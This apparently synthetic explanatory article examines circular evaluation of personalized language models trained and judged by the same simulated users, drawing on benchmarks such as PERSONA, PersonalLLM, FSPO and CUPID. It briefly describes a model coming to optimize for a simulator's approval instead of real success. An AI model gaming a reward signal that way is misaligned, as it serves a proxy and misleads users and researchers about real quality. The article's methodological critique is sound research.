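# Circularity when personalized language models are trained and tested on the same simulated users

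## Simulated users in the training and testing of personalized models

A personalized language model is a chatbot or similar system that adapts its answers to a user based on that user's profile, history or past choices. Two people who ask it where to go in Portugal should get different replies if one travels with toddlers and the other has a bad knee. Kirk, Liu and colleagues note in *PRISM-X* (2026) that personalization is already a standard feature of AI services with hundreds of millions of users. These services typically add facts about the user to the instructions that the model reads before a conversation. Some researchers instead train the model itself on the choices that individual people have made.

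Training a personalized model requires many choices from many people, and testing it properly requires asking the same people whether they like the result. Researchers often replace people in one or both steps with a simulated user, or simulator, which is a model that writes messages, chooses between answers, or does both. If researchers use the same simulator for both steps, a high test score may mean that the personalized model serves people well, or only that it has learned what the simulator rewards.

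### Preference pairs and reward models

The training data consists of preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt (the user's message) and a label showing which answer a given user prefers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that these comparisons are often easier to collect than ideal answers written by experts.

To learn from the labels, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and the chance that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

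$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding five points to both answers changes nothing.

A reward model is a program that estimates these scores. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually build one by giving a language model a small final layer that outputs a single number, then adjusting the whole model until the preferred answer in each pair tends to score higher than the rejected one. A second stage of training tunes a chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the chatbot's original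 behavior.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. The score of an answer becomes β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before the training, and β controls how far the model may drift from that copy. Putting this score into the Bradley-Terry formula yields a loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, for each pair of a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

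$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the most weight on pairs that the current scores rank incorrectly.

Both procedures work the same way whether a person or a program supplied the labels, and both push the model toward the preferences reflected in those labels.

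### How a particular user enters the training

Ordinary preference training pools all users' labels. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model fitted this way amounts to a majority vote. Suppose 70 of 100 users prefer a short answer and 30 prefer a long one. The reward model will predict a 70% chance that each user prefers the short answer, which is 30 points too low for the majority and 70 points too high for the minority.

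In personalized training, each record contains a prompt, two answers, a label showing which answer the user chose, and some information about that user. The simplest way to use this information is to add it to the prompt as text, either as a profile ("68, retired, lives alone") or as a summary of the user's past choices. *FSPO* (2025) describes a variant that puts a few of the user's own labelled pairs in the prompt as examples, so no profile is needed.

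Other methods learn a representation of the user. Li and colleagues proposed training a model to convert each user's identification number into a set of vectors, which are placed before the prompt as if they were extra words. Kirk and colleagues used this method with ten vectors per user, built as a weighted mix from a bank that all users share, so that what the model learns about one person can help with another. The loss is α times the loss with the user's own vectors plus (1 − α) times the loss with a generic set, which is used for people who were not in the training data. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) instead treated each user's reward as a weighted sum of a few base reward functions. Only the weights had to be estimated for a new user, and ten answers from that user were enough.

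A user's past choices can reveal preferences the user never stated. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who asks about a trip to Japan and picks practical tips over a cultural history, then asks about public speaking and picks techniques over a discussion of Aristotle. When the same person asks about blockchain, the system should favor an explanation that uses an everyday analogy over one that covers the cryptography.

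### One invented user, from profile to verdict

A persona is a written account of a person, real or invented, given to a language model so that it answers as that person. An invented one might describe Ruth, a retired nurse of 68 with a sore knee, a modest pension and a dislike of crowds. A researcher can write a persona by hand or have a model produce thousands. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile et al., 2024) started from US census records, while *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah et al., 2024) used no descriptions and made each user a different blend of existing reward models. Simulation can also start from a real individual's chat logs and documents, which *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang et al., 2026) classes as the most fine-grained kind.

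A simulator given Ruth's persona then writes her questions, such as "Where in Portugal could I spend a quiet week in October?", and continues the conversation when the assistant replies. In *CUPID* (2025), a personalization benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and was told to hint at its preferences rather than state them, for instance by pointing to the part of a reply that didn't meet them. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) describes training on such conversations, with simulated users drawn from 289 personas.

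The simulator then labels pairs of answers. One answer to Ruth's question proposes a walking tour of Lisbon's hills, and the other suggests a small town on the flat eastern Algarve with a good bus service. The simulator picks the Algarve, and the pair goes into the training set under Ruth's name. Some studies collect scores instead of choices. *COPE* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used Alibaba's model Qwen-Flash to check each answer against a list of criteria derived from the user's hidden preferences, then return a written comment and a score.

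After training, Ruth asks something new, perhaps whether to choose Madeira or the Azores in spring. The personalized model and an ordinary one both answer, and a judge (the model or person whose verdicts produce the test score) decides which answer is better. The personalized model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins across many users and questions, and 50% means no difference. Kirk and colleagues tried two kinds of simulated judge. One only ranked transcripts of real people's conversations, while the other held the conversations itself before ranking them.

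Suppose a simulator playing Ruth, a retired nurse, favors answers that mention her old profession, such as "as a former nurse, you will know to pack a first-aid kit." Real retired nurses might soon find this tiresome. This would be a simulator quirk, a systematic difference between what a simulator rewards and what the people it stands for would reward. Training teaches the model to mention nursing, and if the same simulator also judges the test, doing so raises the model's score, though no real retired nurse has read the answers. A quirk may be private to one simulator or shared by many, for example because their makers built them from similar language models.

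### The circular setup and its degrees

A study is circular when the same simulator, or a closely related one, supplies both the training preferences and the test verdicts. A study can still use a simulator to invent a user such as Ruth and write her questions without being circular, if real people label the training pairs or judge the answers. Its results will then hold only for the kinds of users and questions that a simulator produces.

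Researchers who evaluate search engines met this problem early, when language models began to replace the human assessors who decide which documents are relevant. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, define circularity as a leak of the evaluation signal into the system under test. Their example is BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by keywords. If a test counted BM25's top ten documents as the relevant ones, BM25 would get a perfect score, and nobody would accept the result. *Judging the Judges* (2025) lists "circular evaluation" among the main risks of using language models as assessors. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), on the automatic grading of written reports, warns that such a leak can arise by accident when two parts of a study rely on the same model or on similar prompts.

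Circularity comes in degrees, according to how much the source of the training labels and the judge have in common.

| Training simulator and test judge | In Ruth's case | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt | One model labels and judges with an identical description of Ruth and identical instructions | Everything, down to reactions to the exact wording of the prompt |
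| Same model, another prompt | The judge gets a reworded description, or acts as a neutral critic | The model's general tastes in style, length and content |
| Same model family | A smaller or newer version of the same product judges | Much of the design and training data |
| Unrelated model | Another developer's model judges | Whatever models pick up from overlapping training text |

The bottom row is not circular as defined above, but it does not guarantee independence. Dietz and colleagues caution that a preference for familiar text may persist after a change of model family. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, add inheritance, a relation that can hold in more than one row, in which one model was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its output. They found that the bias in scores was larger the more closely the models were related.

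The study by Cao and colleagues is a current example of a setup near the top of the table. The same model, Qwen-Flash, gave feedback to a small Qwen assistant during training and scored it afterwards on tasks the assistant had not seen. With feedback after half of the interactions, the average score rose from 2.36 to 4.69 out of 10. The researchers fixed the scoring criteria in advance and inspected them by hand, which left less room for arbitrary judgments by the simulator. They also used a second simulator and a human annotator to check for circularity, which they call "closed-loop bias".

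A test on the simulator that a model trained with is a same-simulator test; a test on a different one is a cross-simulator test.

### Why researchers simulate users

The obvious reason to use simulated users is the cost of human participants. Kirk and colleagues paid 530 people £12 an hour for a session that took 52 minutes on average, so pay alone came to about £5,500 for one comparison of four models. A university can afford that once, but not easily for every variant of a method that a team tries. Zollo and colleagues call human feedback the gold standard but consider it "impractical or even impossible" to gather throughout development.

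Personalized models are harder to test than ordinary chatbots because a stranger cannot say whether an answer suits a particular user. The test needs the same people who gave the original preferences, and many of them may be unavailable later. Kirk and colleagues returned to the participants in PRISM, a 2023 dataset of preference judgments from 1,500 people, and two years later recruited 530 of them, about a third. People's preferences may also change in the meantime. In this group, 92% agreed that their old written preferences still held, though nearly half made edits when given the chance, most of them small.

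A simulator is always available, and other laboratories can rerun it. For these reasons, Castricato and colleagues chose to judge new models with the same GPT-4 preferences that had produced their data. The circularity results from their wish to give every team the same test rather than from an oversight.

Privacy is another reason to simulate users. A model that personalizes over months builds up a lasting record of someone's habits, which few people would want strangers to study. Cao and colleagues, who updated each user's representation over 51 successive interactions, say they simulated users because recruiting people for that many interactions is expensive and because real users' data would need protection.

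### What a high score could mean

These are good reasons to use simulators, but none of them concerns whether simulators choose as people do. Ni and colleagues report that simulated users tend to be unrealistically cooperative, overly polite and too much alike. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the extra training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant, which does not necessarily make it good at imitating the person asking for help. During training, a model can also exploit these differences between simulators and people. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes how a model can come to optimize for the simulator's approval rather than success at the task.

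A personalized model might win 80% of its comparisons when judged by the simulator that trained it. How much this shows about real people depends on how closely the simulator's choices match theirs, which the win rate doesn't measure. The most direct way to find out is a real-user holdout, a set of judgments by real people that researchers exclude from training and model selection and keep for the final test. Kirk and colleagues observe that public research on methods that learn from individual preferences typically relies on simulated users instead.

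## Published benchmarks: who writes, labels and judges

Building a benchmark for personalized models involves writing the users, questions and answers, labeling which answer each user prefers, and judging the finished model. Language models can do all three jobs. Researchers usually name the model they used for each, so readers can trace the source of the training labels and test scores. PERSONA and PersonalLLM, two benchmarks from 2024, use very different kinds of simulated user, but in each, the labels and scores come from the same source.

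### PERSONA: GPT-4 in every role

Castricato and colleagues built 1,586 personas. They drew attributes such as age, income and ancestry from individual records in the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to remove the roughly 8.5% of combinations that made no sense. They then added personality scores, values and quirks, and GPT-4 wrote the open-ended parts of each profile. One persona is a 73-year-old retired manager, born in the Philippines, who supports the Democrats, gardens and talks with her hands.

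The questions came from PRISM, the dataset of real people's judgments that Kirk and colleagues later returned to. Castricato and colleagues kept 3,868 of its 8,011 prompts, dropping very short ones, those without a question mark and those that GPT-4 thought would not divide opinion. They matched prompts with personas at random so that a model could not learn which groups ask about which topics. Some personas therefore get questions they would be unlikely to ask. One published example is a ten-year-old girl whose profile lists her as "Too young to have political views".

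GPT-4 then produced each preference pair in three steps:

1. It answered the prompt without seeing the persona.
2. It read the persona and criticized the answer from that person's point of view.
3. It rewrote the answer to meet the criticism, without openly mentioning the persona's traits.

The dataset labels the rewritten answer as preferred and the original as rejected. The researchers assumed that a persona would always prefer the answer rewritten for it, so nobody chose between the two. Each persona has 200 pairs, half for training and half for testing, and the dataset has 317,200 pairs in total.

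To check the assumption, the researchers had an evaluator play each persona and choose between the two answers, and it chose the rewrite 96% of the time. GPT-4 had written the rewrites and was also the evaluator, so this figure measures how often GPT-4, playing a persona, prefers what it wrote for that persona. A high figure is to be expected whether or not the persona resembles a real person, so the check could only have given a warning if the figure had been low.

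The prompts in the paper's appendix show how easily such data can become biased toward short answers. For every persona, the critique prompt given to GPT-4 stated that "The demographic prefers short answers" and would hate a long one. The rewrite prompt required fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) than the original had. If GPT-4 complied, the preferred answer is the shorter one for all 1,586 personas. A model trained on these pairs could then improve its score a good deal just by being brief, without personalizing its answers. The 96% agreement cannot rule this out, because an evaluator that always picked the shorter answer would agree with nearly every label.

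Castricato and colleagues had two reasons for using GPT-4 throughout. The answers in PRISM came from models of varying ability, so a person might prefer one because it was better rather than because it suited them. Having one strong model write every answer removes that difference. They also wanted to give every team the same test. Both reasons make sense if the aim is to compare how well different methods learn a fixed set of preferences, but they have no bearing on whether real people hold those preferences.

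In the benchmark, a model writes an answer and the judge decides whether it still needs revision to suit the persona. Models given no information about the persona passed about 5% of the time, almost regardless of their size. In another test, the models received the same persona description as the judge and had up to 16 attempts at each question. Meta's Llama 3 70B beat every OpenAI model in that test, so the judge did not simply favor OpenAI's products. But these were off-the-shelf models, so the result doesn't show whether the judge would favor a model trained on PERSONA. Such a model would have been trained on up to 158,600 examples of what GPT-4 wrote to suit these personas.

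### What PERSONA's human check covered

The researchers also recruited 80 people through Prolific, a platform for online studies, and had four of them imitate each of 20 personas. Each participant picked the better answer to each of ten questions. The researchers told them to choose as the persona would, "not based on your personal preferences". They then compared the majority choice of three imitators with the choices of language models playing the same persona.

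They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the two sides agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. With two equally popular options, p_e is 0.5, so agreement on 85% of questions gives a kappa of 0.7. GPT-4's kappa values were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, which the researchers call substantial agreement. However, the paper is inconsistent about GPT-4's agreement with people. It also reports that Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large agreed with people more than GPT-4 did, which would mean that the researchers didn't use the model that best matched people's answers as their judge.

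The check shows that GPT-4 interprets a profile much as strangers do, since a simulator that ignored or misread the profile would have failed. But no participant judged by their own preferences. A 25-year-old who imitates the retired manager has to guess what such women like, and GPT-4 learned from text by people who make similar guesses. If both rely on the same stereotype, kappa will be high even though both are wrong.

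To test the personas themselves, researchers would need people to describe themselves and make their own choices, then check whether GPT-4, given only the descriptions, makes the same choices. Castricato and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the simulated feedback may not perfectly mimic real preferences. Their check is from 2024, and its result does not carry over to a newer simulator.

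### PersonalLLM: users as mixtures of reward models

Zollo and colleagues avoided written personas, partly because they thought it reductive to infer tastes from traits such as race or gender. They also avoided GPT-4 as a judge because it was expensive, opaque and liable to change. Instead they took ten publicly available reward models and defined each user i as a weighted sum of their scores:

$$R^i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_b^i \, RM_b(x,y)$$

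RM_b(x, y) is the score that reward model b gives to answer y to prompt x, and w_b^i is the weight that user i places on that reward model. Suppose, for simplicity, that one reward model favors warmth and another favors detail. A warm answer scores 5 on the first and 1 on the second, and a detailed answer scores 2 and 9. For a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted totals are 4.2 for the warm answer and 3.4 for the detailed one, so the user prefers the warm answer. For a user with the opposite weights, the totals are 1.8 and 7.6, so that user prefers the detailed answer.

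The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of positive numbers that add up to 1. A single setting, α, controls how evenly the weight spreads. If α is very small, almost all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, making the user nearly a copy of one of the ten, while if α is large, the weights even out and all users have nearly the same preferences.

PersonalLLM sets α to 0.05 in its main experiments. The expected sum of a user's squared weights is (α + 1)/(10α + 1), or 0.7 at that setting. It would be 1 if each user's weight were all on one reward model and 0.1 if all ten had equal weight. A typical PersonalLLM user therefore mostly follows one reward model, with smaller contributions from one or two others.

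The dataset has 10,402 prompts, each with answers from eight strong 2024 models. The simulated users disagree about these answers far more than personas do. The most popular answer won a majority of users on only about half of the prompts, compared with nearly 90% when the researchers gave persona descriptions to a single reward model and had it choose for each persona. That comparison may somewhat understate how much personas can disagree, since developers do not usually build reward models for role-play. Still, a benchmark cannot test personalization if its simulated users nearly all agree, because one unpersonalized model can then please them.

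To test how a chatbot could learn from other people's choices, the researchers simulated 10,000 users whose choices form the history and 1,000 new users for the test. Every user is a mixture of the same ten reward models, drawn with the same α, so the new users share any error common to all ten. The same formula picks each user's favorite answers for the history and scores the chatbot's replies in the test.

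Such a score can also rise because a chatbot's answers get better in general, as one of the experiments shows. A small chatbot, Llama 3 8B, saw up to five examples from a user's history before it answered. Its score rose most when the examples were the user's favorite answers, but it also rose when they were the user's least favorite answers, falsely labelled as favorites. Zollo and colleagues explain that all the examples came from stronger models, so imitating even the bad ones improved the chatbot's writing. Correct labels helped more, so the chatbot did learn something about the user, but some of its gain over an unpersonalized chatbot came from the general improvement.

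### The comparison with human survey answers

Zollo and colleagues also compared their simulated population with real people, using OpinionQA, a set of questions from US opinion polls. For each question they calculated the Wasserstein distance W between the two sets of answers, which measures how much of one distribution must move, and how far, to match the other. They report 1 − W, so a score of 1 is a perfect match.

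The simulated users scored 0.839 against the US population as a whole. On a yes-or-no question, that score would mean a gap of about 16 percentage points, such as 60% against 44%. All the language models in the study that introduced the test scored lower, but they were older systems such as OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

This comparison is between groups, not individuals. If 60% of Americans worry about computer programs making hiring decisions and 60% of simulated users do too, the simulation gets a perfect score on that question, even though no simulated user corresponds to a particular American. Personalization also depends on which preferences occur together in the same person. A simulated population could have the right share of people who like jokes and the right share who like short answers, but the wrong share who like both.

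The results for demographic groups have the same limitation. The simulated users came closer than the language models to 59 of 60 groups, but they have no age, race or party of their own, so the researchers could only compare the same simulated population with every group. Among the groups in the paper's main table, the scores run from 0.812 for Republicans to 0.840 for people aged 18 to 29, which suggests that the simulated population is about equally close to all of them. Castricato and colleagues also object to tests of this kind because a model that accurately predicts people's survey choices is not necessarily good at writing answers that suit them.

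### The ImageNet analogy

Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their simulated users are realistic. They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to develop image recognition. Few people need a program to tell 120 breeds of dog apart, but ImageNet was hard enough that progress on it meant progress in real applications. Zollo and colleagues hope progress on PersonalLLM will carry over to real users in the same way.

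For this to work, personalization methods would have to rank in the same order with simulated users as with real ones. Write the benchmark score of method m as S(m) = H(m) + Q(m), where H(m) is what it would score with real people and Q(m) is what simulator quirks add or subtract. The gap between methods a and b is then

$$S(a) - S(b) = [H(a) - H(b)] + [Q(a) - Q(b)]$$

If the simulated users' quirks add the same amount to every method's score, even an unrealistic benchmark ranks the methods correctly. The ranking can be wrong if one method gains more from quirks than another. Suppose method A shows the chatbot five past choices and method B trains it on 100,000 simulated ones. If A would score 3 points higher with real people but B gains 8 more points than A from quirks, B scores 5 points higher on the benchmark. Methods that fit the labels closely have the most opportunity to pick up quirks,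 so this gain is unlikely to be the same for every method.

People also labelled ImageNet's photographs of real dogs, so a program that learns those labels learns something about dogs. PersonalLLM's labels instead teach a program what ten reward models score highly. Researchers could test whether methods that did well on ImageNet also did well on other photographs labelled by people. The equivalent test for PersonalLLM would be to check whether several personalization methods rank the same with simulated users as with real ones. Zollo and colleagues ran all their personalization experiments on simulated users, so their analogy with ImageNet remains a hypothesis.

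### FSPO: how filtering makes users predictable

*FSPO* aims to train a model on simulated preferences and have it work for real people, and it puts more effort into its data than either of the 2024 papers. Its largest task, Roleplay, has 1,500 personas who differ in age, gender and location. GPT-4o wrote the questions, some for everyone and some for a particular group, such as questions about retirement for older people. Models from several developers wrote the answers. To make the answers differ more, the researchers first asked for different viewpoints on each question and then for an answer from each viewpoint. This lowered the average similarity of answers to the same question from at least 0.94 to 0.71, where 1 means identical.

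A language model then read each persona with two answers and picked one. Language models sometimes choose an answer because of its position, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders and threw out the pairs where the choice changed. This is a sensible way to deal with position bias, but it also removes many close calls, because order is most likely to matter when the persona has no clear preference.

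The researchers applied the same filter when calculating win rates. Suppose a judge compares a personalized model with a rival 100 times. It picks the personalized model 50 times and the rival 10 times, and in the other 40 cases its choice depends on the order in which the answers are shown. Excluding those 40 cases gives the personalized model a win rate of 50 out of 60, or 83%. Counting each of them as half a win gives 70%. Real users often find two answers about equally good, and an assistant has to serve them in those cases too.

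The pipeline also fills gaps in the personas. If a description doesn't mention diet, the labelling model might choose a vegan cake recipe in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. To prevent such inconsistencies, the researchers had a model such as GPT-4o go through the pairs. Whenever the description didn't determine a choice, the model picked an answer at random and added a detail to the description so that a later labeller would pick the same answer. The researchers then relabelled all of the user's pairs with the fuller description.

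To measure the effect, they had GPT-4o label the same pairs repeatedly, at a setting that lets its choices vary, and computed the entropy of the labels:

$$H(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p) \ln (1-p)$$

where p is the chance that it picks a given answer. Entropy is 0 if the choice is always the same and about 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) if it is a coin flip. The extra details lowered the average from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. If every pair had the same entropy, this would be a change from a 66–34 split to a 97–3 split.

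No description determines what real people choose. They may choose differently next week because their mood or budget has changed, or because they never cared much about the choice.

The FSPO researchers argue that the random choices make personas less stereotypical, because a user can have any combination of tastes. But a persona may then combine tastes that rarely occur together in real people. The researchers also measured how often users disagreed with each other and regenerated the data if they disagreed too much, so that what a model learned from one user would help with the next, but real users may have less in common.

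These steps all have good engineering reasons, and clean data is easier to learn from. But the test users went through the same steps as the training users, so the test measures success with simulated users whose choices follow almost entirely from a written description. One version of the method uses this directly by guessing the user's description from a few choices before it answers. It won 90.3% of comparisons with an ordinary model, against 82.6% without the guess. A model that received the true description won 90.9%. Recovering almost all of the missing information is an achievement, but real users have no true description to recover, and no judge who decides by reading it.

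GPT-4o judged these comparisons using the same procedure as for the training labels, in which a model reads the user's description and compares two answers. The researchers do not say outright which model produced the training labels. GPT-4o is the most likely candidate, since they used it to measure entropy and mention it for filling in the personas. The test is circular because it reuses the labeling procedure, and it probably reuses the same model too.

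The researchers also ran a trial with 50 real people, where win rates were around 70%, lower than with simulated users. They then applied their method to the real choices in PRISM, where it predicted 82.8% of unseen choices, compared with 61.7% for a method that pools all users. The PRISM test used no simulator for training or testing, but it measures how well a model predicts choices between existing answers, not how well it writes new ones.

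The researchers explain that they could not score new answers on PRISM because its surveys give a judge too little information about each participant. Invented users are appealing partly because they come with as much description as a simulated judge needs. Kirk and colleagues later avoided the problem by asking the participants themselves.

### CUPID: different developers' models

*CUPID* tests whether a model can infer from earlier conversations what a user wants when that depends on the situation. In one example, a researcher prefers classical methods in papers with one colleague and computational methods in papers with another. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 252 personas with their situations and preferences. A simulator then played each user in conversation and gave feedback until a reply fully met the preference. The model under test reads eight such conversations and a new request,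 then must state the relevant preference and write an answer that satisfies it. GPT-4o scores the answer from 1 to 10.

Using models from different developers to write the preferences and judge the answers removes one link between writer and judge that is present in PERSONA. The judge also receives the written preference and a checklist, so its own biases have less room to affect its verdict than if it had to infer what a retired manager would like.

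The researchers had two people check whether the conversations expressed the preferences, and they edited about 9% of the cases by hand. They also compared GPT-4o with human annotators on 230 other examples, to see whether they agreed on when one statement of a preference covers another. Agreement was 0.769 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. These checks show that the conversations contain the preferences and that GPT-4o can match one description with another, but not that anyone holds such preferences. The researchers deliberately made the preferences too specific to guess. For example, one user wants procedures in "numbered micro-steps with verification points after each major section".

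None of the ten models in the study had trained on this data, so the main results are not circular. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were themselves among the ten, which could have given them some advantage. The researchers also released a larger, unchecked set of conversations for training. A team that trains on that set and then reports a CUPID score would be training and testing on the same kind of simulated user.

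The table compares these four projects with the 2026 study by Cao and colleagues.

| Study | Who writes | Who labels for training | Who judges | Check involving people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castricato and colleagues (PERSONA) | GPT-4 writes both answers and part of each persona | Nobody; GPT-4's rewrite counts as preferred | GPT-4 | 80 people imitated 20 personas |
| Zollo and colleagues (PersonalLLM) | Eight language models write the answers | Mixtures of ten reward models | Mixtures of the same ten | Comparison with US opinion polls |
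| *FSPO* (Roleplay task) | GPT-4o writes questions; several developers' models write answers | A model the paper does not name, probably GPT-4o | GPT-4o, by the same procedure | Trial with 50 people |
| *CUPID* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes personas and preferences | Nobody; the models under test are off the shelf | GPT-4o | People checked that conversations express the preferences |
| Cao and colleagues (COPE) | A small Qwen assistant writes the answers | Qwen-Flash, through comments and scores | Qwen-Flash | A human annotator checked for circularity |

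### How common the arrangement is

These five studies are not a random sample, and two recent reviews of work with personas only partly show whether they are typical. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) examined 63 papers from leading AI conferences, dated January 2023 to April 2025 and including PERSONA. Personalization was the most common purpose, at 44%. Only 35% of the papers discussed whether their personas represent any real population. In 60%, the researchers constructed the whole interaction in a way unlikely to resemble normal use, for example by telling the model outright that a person is politically liberal.

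A third of the papers reused an existing persona dataset without changes, so a quirk in one popular dataset can affect many studies. Batzner and colleagues did not count how often one model both labels and judges. Their checklist for better practice covers the target population, the source of the data and the realism of the interaction, among other things, but not who judges, so a team could satisfy every item and still run a circular test.

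Amin, Salminen and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI*, name circularity as a risk. They reviewed 81 articles from a neighboring field, in which designers use personas to picture a product's customers. In some articles, the same language model created and evaluated the personas. Amin and colleagues don't say how many, but only 44 articles described an evaluation, and 12 of those used a language model for it, so at most 12 of the 81 (15%) can have been circular in this way. Far more articles, 37, had no clear evaluation.

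The 15% limit does not apply to personalized models, where automatic judging is much more common. Zollo and colleagues observed in 2024 that researchers often evaluated personalization by describing a user's preferences to GPT-4 and asking it to pick the better answer. It is unknown how many of those studies also took their training labels from GPT-4.

Researchers who avoid using the same model twice may still use closely related ones. OpenAI's GPT models appear in 70 of the 81 articles on design personas, and 53 articles used only one language model. Amin and colleagues recommend using at least two different systems and checking personas against real data. One study they cite compared generated profiles of technology professionals with LinkedIn data. About 72% of the generated professionals had attended elite universities, compared with 9% of the real ones. A second language model might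 have rated those profiles as believable.

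## Theory: why a simulator cannot detect its own errors

As with PersonalLLM, any simulator's score for a personalized model m is the sum of H(m), the score real users would give, and Q(m), the quirk term. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same split for any measure that stands in for a goal, such as citation counts for the value of research. Quirks also occur in practice. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 language-model simulators and found differences in both behavior and feedback.

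When a model is tested on the simulator that trained it, its score combines the score real users would give it with any points added by the simulator's quirks. Suppose a model scores 80 out of 100. Real users might give it 75, with quirks adding 5, or they might give it 40, with quirks adding 40. The simulator's scores would be identical in both cases, so researchers cannot use them to tell which one is true.

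### Why more testing does not help

Extra comparisons reduce random error. A win rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points after 100 comparisons and 0.8 points after 10,000. But the estimate converges on the win rate among simulated users. If real users would prefer the model only 60% of the time, the estimate is still 20 points too high after a million comparisons.

New personas have the same limitation when the same model simulates them. The average score over 1,000 personas is the average of H plus the average of Q, and averaging removes only the quirks that vary at random across personas. A simulator that gives higher scores when Ruth's nursing career is mentioned will probably do the same for a retired manager's career, so averaging doesn't remove this quirk. New prompts can expose reactions to the exact wording of the old ones, but the model's general preferences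 stay the same.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved a version of this for judges that favor elaborate answers. They extended the Bradley-Terry model so that the chance of preferring answer a to answer b is

$$\sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big)$$

Here θ is an answer's true quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the judge's bonus for elaboration, and κ is its preference for whichever answer comes first. If we raise the quality of every elaborate answer by some amount and lower c by the same amount, the changes cancel in every comparison and all the probabilities stay the same. The verdicts therefore cannot show whether elaborate answers win because they are better or because the judge gives them a bonus. The researchers confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons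 added no information about c.

Researchers who correct for length have to assume that length is unrelated to quality. On SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings, people tended to rate longer summaries higher, so the correction reduced the share of the truly best summaries that the method found from 0.52 to 0.43.

Some biases can be detected from the simulator's responses alone. The order of two answers does not affect their quality, so showing each pair in both orders reveals κ. Xu and colleagues could also measure c by presenting the same content in a terse and an elaborate version, because they assumed that the two versions were equally good. A researcher could show a simulator one answer with and without the words "as a former nurse" to measure how much it rewards the phrase. Determining whether that reward is justified would require asking retired nurses.

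Quirks may still be smaller in better models. In the same study, several cheap judges strongly favored elaborate answers, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 found all the best answers without any correction. The researchers could tell because they had built the answers from true and false statements, which gave them an independent measure of quality. For personal preferences, only the person can provide such a measure.

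### An example with two features

The effect of training on a simulator is easiest to see in a small example. The numbers are an illustration, not data.

Suppose training can change two features of a model's answers, the amount of practical detail and the number of references to the user's old profession. A vector v describes the change, and its length can be at most 1. The simulator weights the features by s and the person weights them by h, so their scores are s·v and h·v. To get the highest score from the simulator, training moves as far as it can in the direction of s, which makes v = s/|s|. The results are

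$$\text{simulator's score} = |s|, \qquad \text{person's score} = \frac{h \cdot s}{|s|} = |h| \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between s and h.

Let s = (1, 1), so the simulator rewards both features equally, and let h = (1, −0.5), so the person likes detail but finds the references mildly annoying. The table compares a model trained for the simulator with one trained for the person.

| Model | Change v | Simulator's score | Person's score | Quirk term |
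|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the simulator | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 0.35 | +1.06 |
| Trained for the person | (0.89, −0.45) | 0.45 | 1.12 | −0.67 |

The simulated gain is 1.41, while the person gains 0.35 out of a possible 1.12. If the person disliked the references as much as they liked the detail, with h = (1, −1), the angle would be 90 degrees and the person would gain nothing, but the simulated gain would still be 1.41.

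The simulator also ranks the two models in the wrong order, so a team choosing by simulated score would discard the model that serves the person three times as well.

Dietz and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data from a 2024 competition for search systems. They re-sorted each system's results using Umbrela, a tool in which a language model judges relevance. The re-sorted results were better by human assessors' labels, but Umbrela was much less useful for scoring the systems it had helped. Twelve of them scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the human labels. Umbrela and the human assessors disagreed about which of two re-sorted systems was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the share for the original systems. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) predicts that automatic and human judgments will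 drift further apart as developers build language-model judges into their systems.

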